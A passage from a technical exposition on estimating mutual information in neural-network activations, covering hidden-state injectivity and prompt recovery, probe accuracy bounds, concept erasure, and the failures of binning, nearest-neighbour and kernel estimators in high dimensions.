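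Other positions follow from the same result. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out, the vector at position t depends only on the first t tokens. It is therefore the same as the last-token vector of a prompt that stops there, and it identifies the text up to that token and nothing after it. In "greed can blind love", the vector for "love" can identify all four words. In "love is blind", the vector for "love" is the same as it would be in "love your neighbour", so it cannot show whether the word is a noun or a verb. For a probe that reads a single token's vector, R_t,

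I(Y;R_t) = I(Y; the first t tokens)

at every layer where the theorem holds. The mutual information can rise when attention first brings in the earlier words, and after that it stays constant to the top of the network. If a probe does better at layer 20 than at layer 10 of such a model, the whole difference comes from the approximation gap (apart from sampling error), which is why many researchers prefer to measure usable information.

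*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output, the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Those probabilities also identify the prompt, so information about the prompt can be lost only when the model picks a token.

### Collision tests and prompt recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six kinds of trained model, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They compared the last-token vectors of every pair among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions at any layer. The threshold for a collision was a distance of one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. The researchers then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest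 vectors and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs.

Most of the closest pairs examined were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end. Another test used 10,000 random passages, each followed by the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage, so a network that kept only the information needed for its prediction could discard the passage. In the last layer of Mistral-7B, the two closest vectors were still 3.5 apart.

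These tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they are better evidence about how far apart the vectors are than about whether collisions exist. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the distances between vectors grow with depth and concluded that deeper layers distinguish prompts more sharply. But von Strauss found that the vectors also get longer with depth, and that their separation relative to their length stays roughly the same.

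Distinct vectors also make it possible to recover the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model and the vectors for all positions at one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until the model reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and repeats the process for each later token. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T·V trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour.

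Recovering the text from the last vector alone is much harder, even though, by the theorem, this vector identifies it. Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method to future work. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained a decoder to reconstruct 512-token passages from the final vector of a small next-token model. It got 5.0% of the tokens right, against 4.7% with an untrained transformer. When the transformer was instead trained to reproduce its input, a newly trained decoder of the same kind got 33.5% right, so the method can read a vector of this size when the information is in a convenient form. The next-token model's vector almost certainly determined the passage, but the decoder could extract hardly any of it.

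### Information about the input in ordinary classifiers

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) had worked out when I(X;R) is uninformative in the same way. In networks without randomness whose activation functions always increase, such as tanh, I(X;R) is infinite for a continuous input. For an input with finitely many values, it equals H(X) for all weights except a set of measure zero. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends this to leaky ReLU, which has a small slope below zero where ReLU is flat, but not to ReLU itself or step functions, which behave differently.

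Even a narrow layer can retain all the information about which input it received, because a single real number can distinguish any finite set of inputs. As Goldfeld and colleagues shrank the intervals for the network behind the compression dispute, the curves for all layers, even the one with two units, approached a flat line at the full 12 bits.

A layer can carry infinite information about a continuous input and still discard everything about the label. Suppose the input is a pair of independent continuous numbers, the layer copies the first and discards the second, and the label is the sign of the second. Then I(X;R) is infinite, because the first number has infinitely many digits, but I(Y;R) is zero.

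ReLU networks can lose information about the label too. Lorenzen and colleagues measured mutual information exactly and found a fitting phase, which means that their ReLU layers were losing some label information at the start of training. Those layers were narrow and their activations were rounded, so this doesn't show that wide layers lose much.

### Adding noise

Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X;R) informative by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to the output of every hidden unit as part of the network's computation. I(X;R) is then finite and falls as the activations cluster.

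They illustrated this with a single tanh unit and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 has the positive label. The bias that the unit learns makes its output roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)), and the weight w grows during training. The inputs carry 2 bits. The table gives I(X;R) in bits at three stages of training for several noise levels, using that formula:

| Noise level β | w = 0.2 | w = 1 | w = 5 |
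|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

At w = 1 the four outputs are about −1.000, −0.997, −0.862 and 0.604. Noise of 0.01 hides the difference between the first two, which leaves 1.5 bits. At w = 5 the first three outputs are all within 0.00001 of −1, so even very small noise hides which of the three inputs produced the output. The remaining 0.8 bits are information about whether the input was 3, which is the label. With noise of 1, the first three inputs are already hard to distinguish when training starts, and training mainly moves the fourth output away from the other three. So depending on β, the mutual information over the same training run stays constant, falls late, falls steadily or rises.

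The information about the label also depends on β. If β is 0.01 or less, it is 0.8 bits at all three stages, which suggests that training added nothing. But if β is 1, it rises from less than 0.1 bits to 0.4, which suggests that training supplied most of the information.

Goldfeld and colleagues recommend choosing the noise level β that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but this may not narrow the choice much. Their handwritten-digit classifier made 50 errors without noise, 50 with β at 0.05, 51 at 0.1 and 86 at 0.2. They also sometimes used more noise than was best for accuracy, because estimates need more samples when the noise is small. If the network normally runs without noise and the analyst adds it only for measurement, the result, like a binned estimate, measures how much information imprecise readings of the activations carry.

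The way noise is spread across directions matters as well as its size. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) added noise to stored activations to stop an attacker from identifying the prompt. On Mistral-7B, Bell put the noise in 128 carefully chosen directions. An attacker who picked the prompt with the nearest activation was then right 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% under other kinds of noise that disturbed the model's predictions equally. But an attacker who knew which directions were noisy could ignore them, and was right 100% of the time. Mutual information measures what is available to an attacker with that knowledge, so noise that leaves some directions untouched may remove almost none of it. In a separate test on GPT-2, Bell recovered 94% of prompts from clean activations and none after adding noise to every coordinate, with the most noise where it affected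 predictions least.

### Rounding

All of these theorems treat activations as exact real numbers, and Pimentel and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore the limits of floating-point arithmetic. On a real computer, some prompts must share a last-token activation. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. Each prompt token takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible activations, and the model accepts much longer prompts. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, however, so this tells us little about ordinary text.

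Von Strauss worked out how much rounding is safe. Suppose the two closest activations are a distance m apart, each has d coordinates, and we round every coordinate to a multiple of δ. Each coordinate moves by at most δ/2, so each activation moves by at most √d·δ/2. Two activations cannot meet if each moves by less than m/2, so rounding causes no collisions as long as

δ < m/√d

Von Strauss tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts, and found no collisions at the models' normal 16-bit precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits, which makes the steps 17 times as wide as at 8 bits, produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The method probably exaggerates the problem, because it used one step size per layer, set by the largest activation, so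 a single outlier could make the steps too coarse for the other activations. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the *weights* to 4 bits, but that is a milder test because the activations can still take many more values.

In a wide layer, rounding can be extremely coarse without merging many inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only whether each hidden unit in their digit classifier was positive or negative, and nearly all of 10,000 images had different patterns at every stage of training.

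A few collisions also remove little information about the label. If a fraction p of inputs share their activation with some other input, the activations lose at most p·log₂ K bits of information about a label with K values. For a yes/no label, the loss is at most 0.03 bits when 3% of inputs collide, and it is zero if inputs that share an activation also share a label.

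## How far probe accuracy and mutual information can differ

If a network's layers lose almost no information, most of the variation in probe accuracy between layers comes from the limits of the probes. But accuracy and mutual information can differ even for a probe that knows the true label probabilities p(y|r) and always guesses the most likely label, because accuracy depends only on how often the guess is right, while mutual information also depends on how uncertain the label remains given each activation.

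### Two bounds on the error of an ideal reader

Fano's inequality, from the early 1950s, limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are usually right. Suppose someone guesses one of K labels from the activation and is wrong with probability e. To tell this person the true label, we could first say whether the guess was right. That takes at most h(e) bits on average, where h(e) is again the entropy of a yes/no variable with probability e. If the guess was wrong, picking out the true label from the other K − 1 takes at most log₂(K − 1) more bits. The remaining uncertainty can't exceed the total:

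H(Y|R) ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(K − 1)

This holds for any way of guessing. Geiger's check on the kernel estimate for an MNIST network was the same inequality, rearranged.

A companion bound works in the other direction. For a single activation, let p be the probability of the most likely label, so the ideal reader is wrong with probability 1 − p. With two labels, the remaining uncertainty is h(p). Its graph is an arch that rises from 0 bits at p = 1 to 1 bit at p = ½, and it lies above the straight line between those points, whose height is 2(1 − p). The uncertainty is therefore at least twice the error. (With more labels this is still true. If p is at least ½, merging the other labels leaves h(p) bits, and if p is smaller, the uncertainty is at least −log₂ p, which is more than 2(1 − p).) Averaging over activations gives

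lowest possible error ≤ H(Y|R)/2

Take a balanced yes/no label and an activation that carries 0.5 bits about it, which leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty. By the companion bound, the ideal reader's error is at most 25%. By Fano's inequality, h(e) is at least 0.5, so the error is at least 11%. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between 75% and 89%. It is 75% if half the activations settle the label and the other half reveal nothing, and 89% if every activation leaves odds of 89 to 11. The same calculation for other amounts of information gives these ranges:

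| Mutual information (bits) | Lowest possible accuracy of an ideal reader | Highest possible accuracy of an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 99% |

Probe accuracy and mutual information can rank activations differently, because the ranges of mutual information possible at different accuracies overlap. Suppose a binary label is equally likely to take either value. One activation always leaves odds of 85 to 15, while another determines the label 60% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing about it. The best possible probe is right 85% of the time with the first activation and 80% with the second, but the first carries 0.39 bits about the label and the second carries 0.6.

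The difference can be much larger when there are many labels. With 100 equally common labels, an activation that always narrows the choice to two equally likely ones carries 5.6 of the possible 6.6 bits. An activation that indicates the right label half the time, and leaves the other 99 equally likely when it is wrong, carries only 2.3 bits. The ideal reader is 50% accurate with both.

For a real probe, only Fano's inequality still applies. High accuracy on new data guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information, but low accuracy doesn't rule out a large amount, because the probe may be unable to extract information that the activations contain.

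### Rare concepts and overconfident probes

If a concept is present in 1% of inputs, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 99% of the time but extracts 0 bits of the label's 0.08 bits of entropy. Information can also increase without any change in accuracy. Suppose an activation flags 4% of the inputs, including every input that contains the concept. Only a quarter of the flagged inputs contain it, so the best prediction is still "no" for every input, and accuracy stays at 99%. The flag still carries 0.048 bits of information about the label, or 60% of its entropy.

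Two common alternatives to accuracy don't reward always guessing the more frequent label. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each label. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Always answering "no" scores 0.5 on both measures, and the flag scores 0.985 on both. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses linear probes to predict whether a language model will decide to intervene. Only about 13% of its evaluation examples are opportunities to intervene, so always answering "no" would be about 87% accurate. Its main measure is therefore AUROC.

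AUROC can miss information too. In the two-sign example, the linear score R₁ + R₂ − 1 is −1 when the signs differ and either +1 or −3 when they agree. The score carries the full 1 bit about the label, but its AUROC is 0.5 because pairs that agree score above pairs that differ half the time and below them half the time.

A probe's information estimate also depends on calibration, which means that labels to which it gives a probability of 90% turn out to be right 90% of the time. An earlier example had a probe with an accuracy of 90% that gave every guess a probability of 99.99%, and its estimate was −0.33 bits. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, worked out how far accuracy and such an estimate can diverge. If a probe has accuracy a on K labels and never gives the true label a probability below ε, its estimate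 lies between

H(Y) − a·log₂ K − (1 − a)·log₂(1/ε)  and  H(Y) − (1 − a)

The upper limit holds because when the probe guesses wrong, it has given the true label a probability below one half, so its log loss on that example is at least 1 bit. For a balanced yes/no label, an accuracy of 90% and an ε of 0.0001, the estimate could be anywhere from −1.2 to 0.9 bits. Choi and colleagues consider extreme cases unlikely in practice.

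Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct by dividing all of the probe's scores by a constant chosen on separate examples. In the −0.33-bit example, dividing by 4.2 lowers each 99.99% confidence to 90%. The probe's guesses stay the same, but the estimate rises to 0.53 bits, the true mutual information.

### More dimensions than examples

Overconfidence often comes from having too few training examples. If a linear probe separates its training examples perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the training loss. Unless something limits the weights, training pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1.

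With enough dimensions, perfect separation is possible for *any* labels. Cover's counting theorem, from 1965, gives the number of ways to label m points in n dimensions so that a hyperplane through the origin separates the two labels. In the form that appears in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), the number is

2·[C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)]

where C(m−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m − 1. The points must be in general position, which means that any n of them are linearly independent. A probe's constant term counts as an extra dimension, so for the four corners of a square, m is 4 and n is 3. The theorem then gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. The two exceptions are the product of the signs and its opposite.

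Dividing by 2^m gives the probability that a hyperplane can separate random labels on m points in n dimensions. This equals the probability of getting at most n − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when there are no more points than dimensions and exactly ½ when there are twice as many. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that in high dimensions the probability drops abruptly, approaching a step function. For an activation with 4,096 entries, a linear probe can fit any labels on 2,000 examples. It can almost certainly fit random labels on 7,400 examples, and almost certainly can't on 9,000. A training accuracy of 100% on 2,000 examples is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the concept, because the probe could do equally well if the labels were coin tosses.

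Real activations often lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions. If they lay exactly in it, they would not be in general position, and a hyperplane could separate fewer labellings, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out. Small deviations from the subspace can still let a probe fit random labels, but only with very large weights. The usual form of regularisation penalises large weights, which discourages such solutions and also limits overconfidence.

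A probe trained on random labels scores about 50% on held-out data, however well it fitted its training examples. With 500 test examples, the standard error of that score is 2.2 percentage points. If someone tests 32 layers of a network and reports the best score, the expected result is almost 55% even when no layer carries any information, assuming the layers' errors are independent. Researchers should therefore choose the layer and the penalty strength on a separate validation set.

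A shuffled-label control shows how high a score the whole probing procedure produces by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, which destroys any relation to the activations, then repeats every step, including the choice of layer and settings, and does this for many shuffles. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this leaves no link between words and tags for a probe to learn.

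Shuffling doesn't reveal whether a probe has found the intended concept or something correlated with it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) built linear probes to exploit such accidental correlations, and they were nearly as accurate as ordinary probes. Mutual information has the same weakness, because it includes every association in the population. If the true statements in a dataset tend to be shorter than the false ones, an activation that records only length carries information about truth.

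### The peak in the middle layers of a speech model

Choi and colleagues compared accuracy and information estimates across the 24 transformer layers of XLS-R, a model trained on unlabelled speech in many languages. They cut recordings in six languages into single words and phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. They averaged each layer's activations over each clip and trained linear probes to identify 76 words or 99 phonemes. For comparison, they also trained probes with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, and fine-tuned all of the model's remaining layers as one large probe.

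For words, the linear probe's information estimate was highest in the middle layers. Hidden-layer probes gave higher estimates than linear ones, and fine-tuning the remaining layers gave the highest. The fine-tuned estimates fell steeply only near the top, where few layers remained to fine-tune. Choi and colleagues concluded that the upper layers still contained the information about words, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't extract. In their account, mutual information can only fall with depth, but the labels may become easier to separate, so the linear estimate peaks where the combination of these effects is best for a linear probe.

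The peak also depended on the task. Choi and colleagues found no peak for phonemes, and the peak for words faded when they kept only the more common words, which left fewer labels and more examples of each. There may therefore be no best layer for words in general.

In the early layers, the fine-tuned probe was slightly less accurate than the linear probe but had a higher information estimate. It must have given the true words a higher log probability on average, perhaps because it was less confident when it was wrong.

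The rise towards the middle layers may partly reflect a real increase in mutual information. The linear probes received an average over time, and the true mutual information between the word and this average can increase with depth, as it can for a single token's vector. Averaging discards order, so "tap" and "pat" could have similar averages in an early layer, but later layers mix in information about neighbouring sounds, which can make the averages differ. The fine-tuned layers take the full sequence as input, so their higher estimates in the early layers don't show that the average contained information a linear probe failed to extract.

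Choi and colleagues also suggest using a linear probe's margin to measure the quality of a representation. Their reason is that if the probe separates two balanced labels with a margin d between their scores, its information estimate can be within e^(−d) nats of the true value. But doubling the probe's weights doubles the margin without changing the activations, so comparing margins makes sense only if the weights have a fixed size.

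### Erasing a concept

The goal of concept erasure is to edit activations so that nobody can recover a concept, such as a person's gender, while keeping everything else. *LEACE* (2023) introduced the best-known linear method, also called LEACE, and proved that no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same average activation. The proof of the "if" part resembles the argument for the two signs. Because the loss is convex, a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, the probe makes the same prediction for all of them there, so its overall loss is at least that of a constant prediction.

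LEACE makes the average activation the same for every label while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes/no concept, it removes one direction out of hundreds or thousands. In the two-sign example, the average activation is already (0, 0) for both labels, so LEACE would change nothing and the full bit of mutual information would remain.

LEACE reduced linear probes for gender to chance on BERT's activations for short biographies, while the accuracy of a linear classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE against stronger probes, using activations from four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. Linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the examples used to fit LEACE, as the theorem guarantees, and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new ones. Probes with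 hidden layers still reached 0.863 to 0.903.

He and colleagues also found that LEACE can hide information it was supposed to keep. They used it to erase the presence of a chest tube from the activations of chest X-rays. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the tube and the diagnosis often occur together. After erasure, the AUROC of a linear probe for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a nonlinear probe's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

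A linear probe trained before the activations were edited can suggest that the edit removed information that a new linear probe could still recover. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), removing a set of directions associated with language identity brought an existing probe's accuracy close to the shuffled-label level in some settings. A new linear probe trained on the edited activations was more than 99.7% accurate in every setting.

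Nonlinear erasure is harder because there is no known formula for it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) brought probes close to chance, and the concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026), Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham proposed a method designed to keep everything in the activation except the concept. An encoder network turns the activation into a code, and a decoder network reconstructs the activation from the code and the true concept label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the code and the concept. Simai and colleagues assumed that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. They proved that the code then contains all the information in the activation except the concept, provided that the code is exactly independent of the concept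 and the reconstruction is perfect. Training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee that a network meets these two conditions.

On BERT's activations for the biographies, where 53.7% of the people were men, they attacked the code with several kinds of probe:

| Probe trained on the erased code | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with four layers | 55.6% | 73.3% |
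| Support-vector machine with curved boundaries | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Vote among the nearest training examples | 56.8% | 74.8% |

Before erasure, a neural network identified gender more than 99% of the time and profession about 80.5% of the time. The strongest earlier method lowered gender accuracy to about 56%, but it also lowered profession accuracy to between 56% and 61%. Some loss of profession accuracy is unavoidable in this dataset because profession and gender are correlated, so a code that predicted profession perfectly would also reveal something about gender.

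These accuracies leave the amount of remaining information quite uncertain. Even if the nearest-neighbour probe were as accurate as any probe could be, its accuracy of 56.8% could mean anything from about 0.01 to 0.13 bits about gender. If a better probe is possible, there could be more. Simai and colleagues also tested directly for dependence, on tweets from which they had erased the writer's dialect. With 1,000 tweets at a time, none of the 20 tests on either of two datasets detected dependence. With 5,000, 13 of 20 detected it on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other, so some information about dialect had survived the erasure.

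*LEACE* conjectures that erasing a concept against every nonlinear probe is intractable in general without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. An activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and erasing the concept would then probably be at least as hard as decrypting it.

### Whether the network uses the concept

Neither probe accuracy nor mutual information can show whether the network uses a concept, because both depend only on the labels and the activations at one layer. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether its output changes.

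The layer where a probe reads a concept best may not be the layer where the concept affects the model's output most. In the LEACE experiments, erasing part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time hurt word prediction most at layer 11, although linear probes read part of speech best in earlier layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. The researchers split the activations into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

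In a more controlled experiment, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Predicting a closing bracket requires identifying the most recent bracket that is still open, but doesn't strictly require the depth, which is the number of brackets currently open. A probe could nonetheless estimate depth from the activations, and its estimates had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true values.

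Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions that the probe used for depth. In the harder versions of the task, the network's accuracy at matching distant brackets did not fall. When they blocked the second layer's attention to the matching opening bracket, accuracy fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a random position. The network therefore relied on finding the matching bracket, and it did not need the depth directions where the researchers removed them.

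This doesn't prove that the network never uses depth. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the calculation that decides where attention goes and found that the depth and distance signals played a part in it. The network could also have read depth from directions the probe didn't use, just as the retrained probes could still identify the language after researchers removed the directions associated with it.

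## Binning, nearest-neighbour and kernel estimates in thousands of dimensions

A probe's expected loss gives a lower bound on mutual information, but a weak probe can make the bound very loose. Some older methods estimate I(Y;R) without a probe, directly from a sample of activations and labels, by counting how often the two occur together or by measuring distances between activations. These methods work well for one or two coordinates. With thousands of coordinates they fail in different ways, and their estimates can still look reasonable.

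### Counting examples in cells

Binning cuts each coordinate of the activation into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, and every example falls into exactly one cell. Counting the labels in each cell then gives

estimate = H(Y) − Σ (share of examples in the cell) × (entropy of the labels in the cell)

The coarsest useful binning splits each coordinate into two intervals. With 4,096 coordinates, this makes 2^4096 cells, a number with 1,234 digits, so almost every example has a cell to itself. A single example has only one label, so the entropy within its cell is zero, and the estimate equals H(Y), the highest possible value. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the estimate, because each example is still alone in its cell.

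This happens with far fewer than 4,096 coordinates. The table shows the average estimate for 10,000 examples with a balanced yes/no label that is unrelated to the activation. The coordinates are independent of each other, and each is split into two bins at its middle.

| Coordinates | Cells | Average estimate when the true value is 0 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.08 |
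| 15 | 32,768 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.995 |

Binning is equivalent to training a probe that memorises a lookup table of cells and then scoring it on its training data. The table would be useless on new examples, since nearly all of them would fall into cells that held no training examples. Subtracting the estimate for shuffled labels doesn't fix this. If the real and shuffled labels both give 1 bit, the difference is zero whether the activation determines the label or is unrelated to it.

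Counting works well for one neuron and one yes/no concept because there are only four combinations. Suppose a concept is present in 1,000 of 10,000 inputs, and a neuron is active on 400 inputs, 300 of which contain the concept. The neuron's state carries 0.075 bits about the concept, 16% of the label's entropy. Chance alone would add less than 0.0001 bits on average. Chance has a larger effect when someone scores 4,096 neurons and reports the best one. With shuffled labels, the highest score would typically be about 0.001 bits for 10,000 inputs and about 0.1 bits for 100.

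Scoring neurons one at a time also misses information that they carry only in combination. In the two-sign example, each coordinate alone scores 0 bits, although the pair determines the label.

A compromise is to learn the cells by training a network to assign each activation to one of, say, 64 codes. Mutual information is then estimated from how often each code occurs with each label. With 10,000 examples and a yes/no label, chance adds only about 0.005 bits to the estimate. The code is a function of the activation, so by the data-processing inequality it can't carry more information about the label than the activation does.

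The amount of information lost depends on how the network learned the codes. Networks often learn them by reconstructing the activation, which favours the directions in which activations vary most. The codes could easily contain no information about a concept that accounts for 0.1% of the variance. A different number of codes or a different training run would give a different estimate for the same activations, so the absolute value means little by itself. Comparing estimates between two layers is safer, but assumes that the codes lose about as much information at both layers.

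### Distances between neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods let the size of each cell adapt to the data. The best known is the Kraskov estimator, from 2004, which works on two continuous variables X and Z. It has three steps for each of the N examples:

1. Find the example's k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. The distance between two examples is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Z. Call the result ε.
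2. Count the other examples whose X is less than ε away, whatever their Z. Call this n_x.
3. Count the other examples whose Z is less than ε away, whatever their X. Call this n_z.

The estimate, in nats, is

ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_z + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If X and Z are independent, many examples have a similar X but a very different Z, so the counts are large and the estimate is near zero. If X and Z are closely related, examples that are close in X are also close in Z, and the counts stay near k.

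Ross adapted the idea in 2014 to a label with few values. For each example, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour *with the same label*, then count all the examples within that distance, whatever their label. Call this count m. If N_y examples share the label, the example contributes

ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

and the estimate is the average contribution. Take 1,000 examples, half with each label, and k = 3. If an example's three nearest neighbours all have its own label, m is 3 and the contribution is 1 bit. If three examples with the other label are mixed in with them, m is 6 and the contribution is −0.13 bits. Averages can therefore come out slightly negative when the true information is near zero.

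Unlike binning, Ross's method gives about 0 bits for shuffled labels even in thousands of dimensions. But it can also give a low value when the activations contain plenty of information about the concept.

Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and a balanced yes/no concept shifts one of them by 4. A linear probe that thresholds this coordinate halfway between the two averages is right 97.7% of the time. The mutual information between the activation and the concept is 0.91 bits.

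The squared distance between two activations is the sum of 4,096 squared differences. For two examples with the same label, it averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of about 181. Different labels add only 16 on average. An example's nearest neighbours are therefore mostly the ones whose noise happens to resemble its own, and their labels match its label only slightly more often than chance. With 1,000 examples and k = 3, about 57% match, and Ross's estimate averages roughly 0.2 bits. A million examples would only raise these figures to about 61% and 0.3 bits, because in so many dimensions even the closest of a million examples is far away.

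The estimate also depends on the units of each coordinate. Multiplying the concept's coordinate by 20 doesn't change the mutual information, but it makes that coordinate dominate the distances, so the estimator would recover most of the 0.91 bits. Choosing the right factor requires knowing which coordinate matters, and learning this from the labels amounts to training a probe.

Estimation is probably easier with real activations than in this example, because they often vary mainly in a few directions. With 50 directions of noise, squared distances would vary by only about 20, compared with the concept's contribution of 16. Researchers can also reduce the dimensions first, as Sakamoto and Sato did before estimating information from neighbours. But doing this without using the labels risks discarding information about the concept, which no estimator can then recover.

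The Kraskov estimator has a separate problem when two variables are very strongly dependent. The counts n_x and n_z can't be smaller than k − 1, so the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), however closely related the variables are. With 1,000 examples and k = 3, that limit is 8.6 bits. Suppose X is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and Z is X plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.0001. Their mutual information is 13.3 bits. Raising the limit to that value takes about 25,000 examples, and each further bit doubles the number of examples needed.

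Gao and colleagues proved in 2015 that the number of examples nearest-neighbour estimators need grows exponentially with the true mutual information. These estimators rely on the examples being spread fairly evenly over the small box around each point, but when the dependence is strong, the examples lie along a thin ridge that fills little of the box.

This limit is harmless for a yes/no label, because the mutual information is at most 1 bit. It matters a great deal when estimating the information an activation contains about the input or about another layer's activation, because that information can be very large or infinite.

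### Kernels and HSIC

Kernel methods use a smooth measure of similarity instead of cells or neighbours. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(r, r′) = exp(−‖r − r′‖² / (2σ²))

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

Saxe and colleagues used such a kernel to estimate probabilities for small networks, placing a Gaussian cloud around each activation. In the 4,096-coordinate example, two activations are typically about 90 standard deviations apart. Clouds one standard deviation wide would never overlap, so each example would again be isolated and the estimate would be H(Y) for any labels. Much wider clouds would overlap, but would also blur the two values of the concept together.

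HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, avoids estimating probabilities altogether. It measures whether pairs of examples with similar activations also tend to have similar labels. If (R′, Y′) is a second example drawn independently of (R, Y), and l is a kernel for the labels, then

HSIC = E[k(R,R′)·l(Y,Y′)] + E[k(R,R′)]·E[l(Y,Y′)] − 2·E[ k̄(R)·l̄(Y) ]

where E is an average over the population, k̄(R) is the average similarity of R to all other activations, and l̄(Y) is the same for labels. To estimate it from n examples, one fills an n × n table K with the similarities between activations and a second table L with the similarities between labels, and computes

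tr(K C L C) / (n − 1)²

Multiplying by C subtracts the row or column averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries.

With Gaussian kernels, HSIC, like mutual information, is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so it is a good test for dependence. It clearly detects the dependence in the example where nearest-neighbour estimates fail. With 1,000 examples, a bandwidth of about 90, and a label kernel that is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, the HSIC estimate averages about 0.00034. With shuffled labels it averages about 0.00020, and varies by only about 0.000003 from one shuffle to another. HSIC works here because it averages over all half a million pairs, so the noise in any single distance matters little.

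The value 0.00034 does not, however, lead back to the 0.91 bits. A simple case shows how little the two scales have in common. Suppose the activations form several equally common groups, far apart compared with the bandwidth, and the label names the group. Both kernels are then 1 within a group and 0 between groups. With g groups, the mutual information is log₂ g, while HSIC is (g − 1)/g²:

| Number of groups | Mutual information (bits) | HSIC |
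|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.06 |

Mutual information goes up while HSIC goes down. The kernel bandwidth affects HSIC just as much. For two groups 100 units apart, HSIC is 0.22 with a bandwidth of 50 and 0.008 with a bandwidth of 400, although the activation carries exactly 1 bit about the label in both cases.

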